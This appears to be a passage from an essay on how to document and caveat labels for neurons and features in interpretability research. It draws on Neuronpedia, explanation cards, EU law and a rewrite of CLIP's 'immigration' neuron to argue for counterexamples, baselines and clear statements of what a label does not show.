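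A typical feature page identifies the data searched (24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from SlimPajama, a public collection) and the model used to explain the feature (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). It gives the feature's activation rate as 0.046%, or about one token in 2,200. It lists the output words that the feature promotes most strongly, including "explanation" and "understanding". These words hint at the feature's effect but don't show how the model's answers would change.

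Other pages on the site document how it labels features. In one method, the explainer receives 24 tokens around the strongest activation, which could easily be too few to show that a feature responds only in hospital notes or legal documents. One of the site's scoring methods tests labels on examples from across the range of activation, which is better than testing them only on the strongest ones.

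Neuronpedia therefore provides much of what the first four items in the table require. Its summary of what the pages contain does not list random baselines, results by group or unsupported claims. These three are harder to automate, and they matter most when a label names a group of people.

### Stating what people can't conclude

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the last item in the table. In one example, a bank's model rejects a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her she needs $14,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome.

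She decides to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that having more than $14,000 won't count against her. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false, and she couldn't tell from the explanation.

To write an explanation card, the bank first works out how far the applicant's other details can change before the advice fails, then describes those limits in plain words. Günther and colleagues built a sample card from German credit data. It advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks, but warns that this may no longer work if he changes his job or opens a checking account. Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could lose them the loan. The card also says that his housing makes no difference.

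Their second card is for doctors who use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. Suppose a chart shows that the contribution of age to a patient's predicted risk of heart disease rises with age. The model would not necessarily predict a higher risk if the patient were older, as a doctor might conclude, because changing the age can also change the other contributions. If adding ten years raises the contribution of age by 0.1 but lowers the contribution of chest pain during exercise by 0.2, the prediction falls by 0.1.

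To check for this, a program takes patients similar to the one in question, varies their ages and records how the predictions change. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two dotted lines on the chart. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the chart to judge how age affects the prediction.

Günther and colleagues also prove when such a chart is approximately right. Suppose the model has d inputs and, among similar patients, the variance in each input's SHAP value that the input itself does not explain is at most ε. Then a sum of separate scores for each input approximates the model's predictions for those patients with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With an ε of 0.0001, this bound is 0.01 for 10 inputs and 1 for 100 inputs. A bound of 1 guarantees very little if the predictions are probabilities.

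Researchers could state similar limits for features, for instance that nobody has tested a label outside English. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that cards can't make every explanation useful, but cards can show when one is useless.

### Disclosing the assumptions behind causal claims

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls for comparable disclosure in interpretability papers. The abstract would state whether the main claim is causal and, if so, how the researchers established it. The paper would then list its assumptions, what evidence would count against each one, and how the conclusion would change if it failed. For example, a paper on steering could show that changing a feature changes the output, but it would have to list the assumption that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found the model's own units rather than just one convenient way of dividing up its activations.

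Lin and Liu checked ten prominent papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also report finding none in a larger set of 30 papers, but this adds little evidence because the coders saw only the title, abstract and basic details of each paper, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. The ten-paper check is better evidence, but it relied on one coder and a hand-picked sample.

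*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers a shorter checklist. It warns against inferring causes from probes alone, claiming to have found "the" mechanism without testing alternatives, and generalising from a single dataset. Language models rated up to 186 claims from the field and judged that 34% to 51% of them went beyond what the method could support, depending on the model. Because the raters disagreed this much, the figures are only a rough guide to how common overclaiming is.

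*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on a minimum set of tests and label claims that have not gone through them "largely uncertain". It also proposes publishing results in a form that other people's programs can check.

### What the law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with serious effects. Where the law permits such decisions, people can contest them (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Günther and colleagues cite a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, as confirming that people are owed some form of explanation.

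The EU's AI Act goes further but is not yet fully in force. Article 13 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to give the organisations using them enough information to interpret the outputs. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 86, on the right to a clear explanation, was not postponed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those were postponed, so it is unclear how far people can rely on the right before those dates.

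European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that will guide companies. Günther and colleagues think explanation cards could help satisfy both articles, but no court or regulator has confirmed that. All these rules concern AI systems used on people, so researchers who name a neuron in a paper can present it however they like.

### Rewriting the "immigration neuron"

In 2021 OpenAI announced that its image model CLIP had an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. The table expands that statement into a full record, with "Missing" marking information that is not in the announcement.

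| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Neuron 395, near the end of CLIP's image encoder | Known |
| Data searched | Photographs, printed words and synthetic images, from collections the announcement does not name | Partly known |
| Source of the label | OpenAI's researchers, after viewing hundreds of images. Their paper apparently also calls it "Immigration/Mexico" and "illegal immigration" | Known |
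| Score | How well the label predicts new activations | Missing |
| Examples across the range | Latin America on a map and the names of its countries, but no breakdown of weaker activations | Partly known |
| Counterexamples | Immigration elsewhere, and Latin American scenes unrelated to immigration | Missing |
| Random baseline | Whether random directions give equally clear patterns | Missing |
| Results by group | How strongly the neuron responds to pictures of Latin Americans and of other people | Missing |
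| Uncertainty | A general warning in the paper that neurons can respond weakly to parts of maps by accident, but no figures | Partly known |
| Effect on outputs | Whether switching the neuron off changes which captions CLIP matches to a picture | Missing |
| Claims not supported | That CLIP takes Latin Americans for immigrants or treats them worse than others | Can be added now |

The counterexamples are the most urgent gap, because maps and country names support the label "Latin America" at least as well as "immigration". Three sets of pictures could separate the likely meanings:

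| Pictures | If it means "Latin America" | If it means "immigration" | If it means "immigration from Latin America" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants crossing from Mexico into the US | Active | Active | Active |
| Syrian refugees arriving in Greece | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A street market in Lima | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The neuron might be active for all three sets but more strongly for one than another, so the researcher should report its average activation for each set. Because OpenAI released the model's weights, anyone with suitable pictures could run this test.

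For now, a fair short description would be: "Neuron 395 in CLIP responds to maps of Latin America and to the names of Latin American countries. OpenAI's researchers labelled it 'immigration'. The announcement does not show whether the neuron affects how CLIP treats pictures of people." This is longer than the original, but it separates what the researchers observed from the label they chose.

### Names or numbers?

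Descriptive names can mislead, but large collections would be almost unusable with only numbers such as "neuron 395". People search Neuronpedia's millions of features partly by the meaning of their labels. Using only numbers would also hide the findings most worth checking, since an auditor looking for stereotypes about migrants would have no reason to open the page for neuron 395.

A better compromise is to keep the number and describe what activates the unit, as in "395: maps and names of Latin American countries". The number also distinguishes features that share a label. If a label is only an interpretation, its author can mark it as one, much as Mitchell and colleagues mark group labels as "perceived". Vivid names are fine in a talk or demonstration, as long as the published record includes the description.

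### Offensive associations

It is harder to decide whether to publish an association that insults a group of people. If OpenAI had withheld its finding about dark-skinned people and gorillas, it would have spared readers a racist comparison but left developers unaware of a serious fault.

Mitchell and colleagues' second sample model card is a good argument for disclosure. It compares the first and fifth versions of a program that rates how toxic a comment is. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", while the fifth performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the developers might have found and reduced some of these biases sooner if such cards had been a standard part of releasing a product.

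Researchers can disclose a finding without publishing all the material behind it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* reports overall measurements but leaves out harmful prompts, because better methods for locating a model's parts could also help someone attack it. When researchers find an offensive association, they can report how strong it is and how they tested it without reproducing the insulting images. They should be most reluctant to publish when the evidence is only a handful of top examples, since a false report would spread the insult without identifying a real fault to fix.

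Content warnings are easy to add and prepare readers for upsetting material, but they do not indicate whether a finding is true. Model cards, fact sheets and saliency cards do not require them. A warning above the results for a neuron that responds to maps could even mislead readers by implying an offensive association that nobody has demonstrated.

When a label names a group of people, members of that group should probably review it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that model cards mention any outside review or testing with a specific community. A reviewer from Ghana, for example, might quickly have questioned the name of CLIP's "East Africa" neuron.

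A few reviewers can't speak for the whole group that a label describes, and they can't tell from their knowledge of its culture whether a neuron affects the model's output. Reviewers should see the activating examples before the proposed label, so that the label doesn't anchor their judgement. Researchers should pay reviewers for correcting how others describe their group.

### Do records and caveats change what people conclude?

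The most direct evidence comes from Boggust and colleagues, who interviewed nine people, including machine learning researchers, a computational biologist and a radiologist. Eight had used saliency methods before and had mostly chosen them for their popularity. After discussing the ten attributes and seeing sample cards, they chose methods based on what their work required, often within a few minutes. One developer who had wanted methods to be "faithful" in general could then specify which kinds of sensitivity mattered.

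The people interviewed also differed in how many features they wanted a method to highlight. The biologist wanted as few as possible, because her colleagues had to check long protein sequences by hand. A developer wanted every relevant feature, so as not to miss an error. A single overall score for each method would have served one of them badly.

But the study had no comparison group, so any structured conversation about people's needs might have worked as well. The interviewers had also designed the cards and recruited four of the nine participants from their professional network. The interviews were about choosing a method, which is a different task from interpreting a finding about a model.

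*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, offers even less direct evidence. It found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models, but more downloads don't show that anyone understood a model better. Günther and colleagues leave user tests of their cards to future work.

Caveats may prevent fewer misreadings than researchers hope. Journalists may leave them out, as the *Fortune* article on CLIP did with an important one. Sokol and Flach cite research suggesting that people are more inclined to believe something merely because it comes with an explanation, so a long, official-looking record could increase readers' confidence in a weak label.

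Researchers could test whether the caveat helps with an experiment. They would give one group the original statement about the immigration neuron, another the rewritten version, and a third a placebo of the same length with irrelevant technical details. They would then ask everyone whether CLIP treats Latin Americans unfairly and whether someone should test for it. A useful caveat would make people less sure that CLIP is unfair without making them less willing to support testing.

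### Cost and self-protection

People may not read records, even if the records would help them. Mitchell and colleagues' two-page limit helps, and so does showing different readers different views of the record. The most important caveat should still go in the sentence journalists are likely to quote, because few readers will look up the record.

Sokol and Flach concede that filling in a complete fact sheet takes a lot of time and labour, but say that its authors can do it gradually and other people can contribute. Günther and colleagues suggest text templates that a program fills in with the results for each case. Neither solution makes it practical to collect careful counterexamples for 50 million units. It would be sensible to generate a record automatically for every unit, and to write a full one for any unit that supports a published claim or whose label names a group of people.

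The most serious objection is that records may protect the people who write them more than the public. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card is only as reliable as its writer, and doubt that standards could soon prevent misleading cards. They recommend combining cards with outside audits. Lin and Liu worry that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to reject empty lists. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the related concern that model cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

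When a bank explains a model's decision to an applicant, a vague caveat such as "explanations may be inaccurate" mainly protects the bank. It applies to every customer, doesn't help any of them decide what to do, and can never turn out to be wrong. An applicant can act on a specific caveat such as "This advice may fail if you change your job." If the bank instead promises that changing jobs makes no difference and then rejects her because she did, she can show that the promise was wrong.
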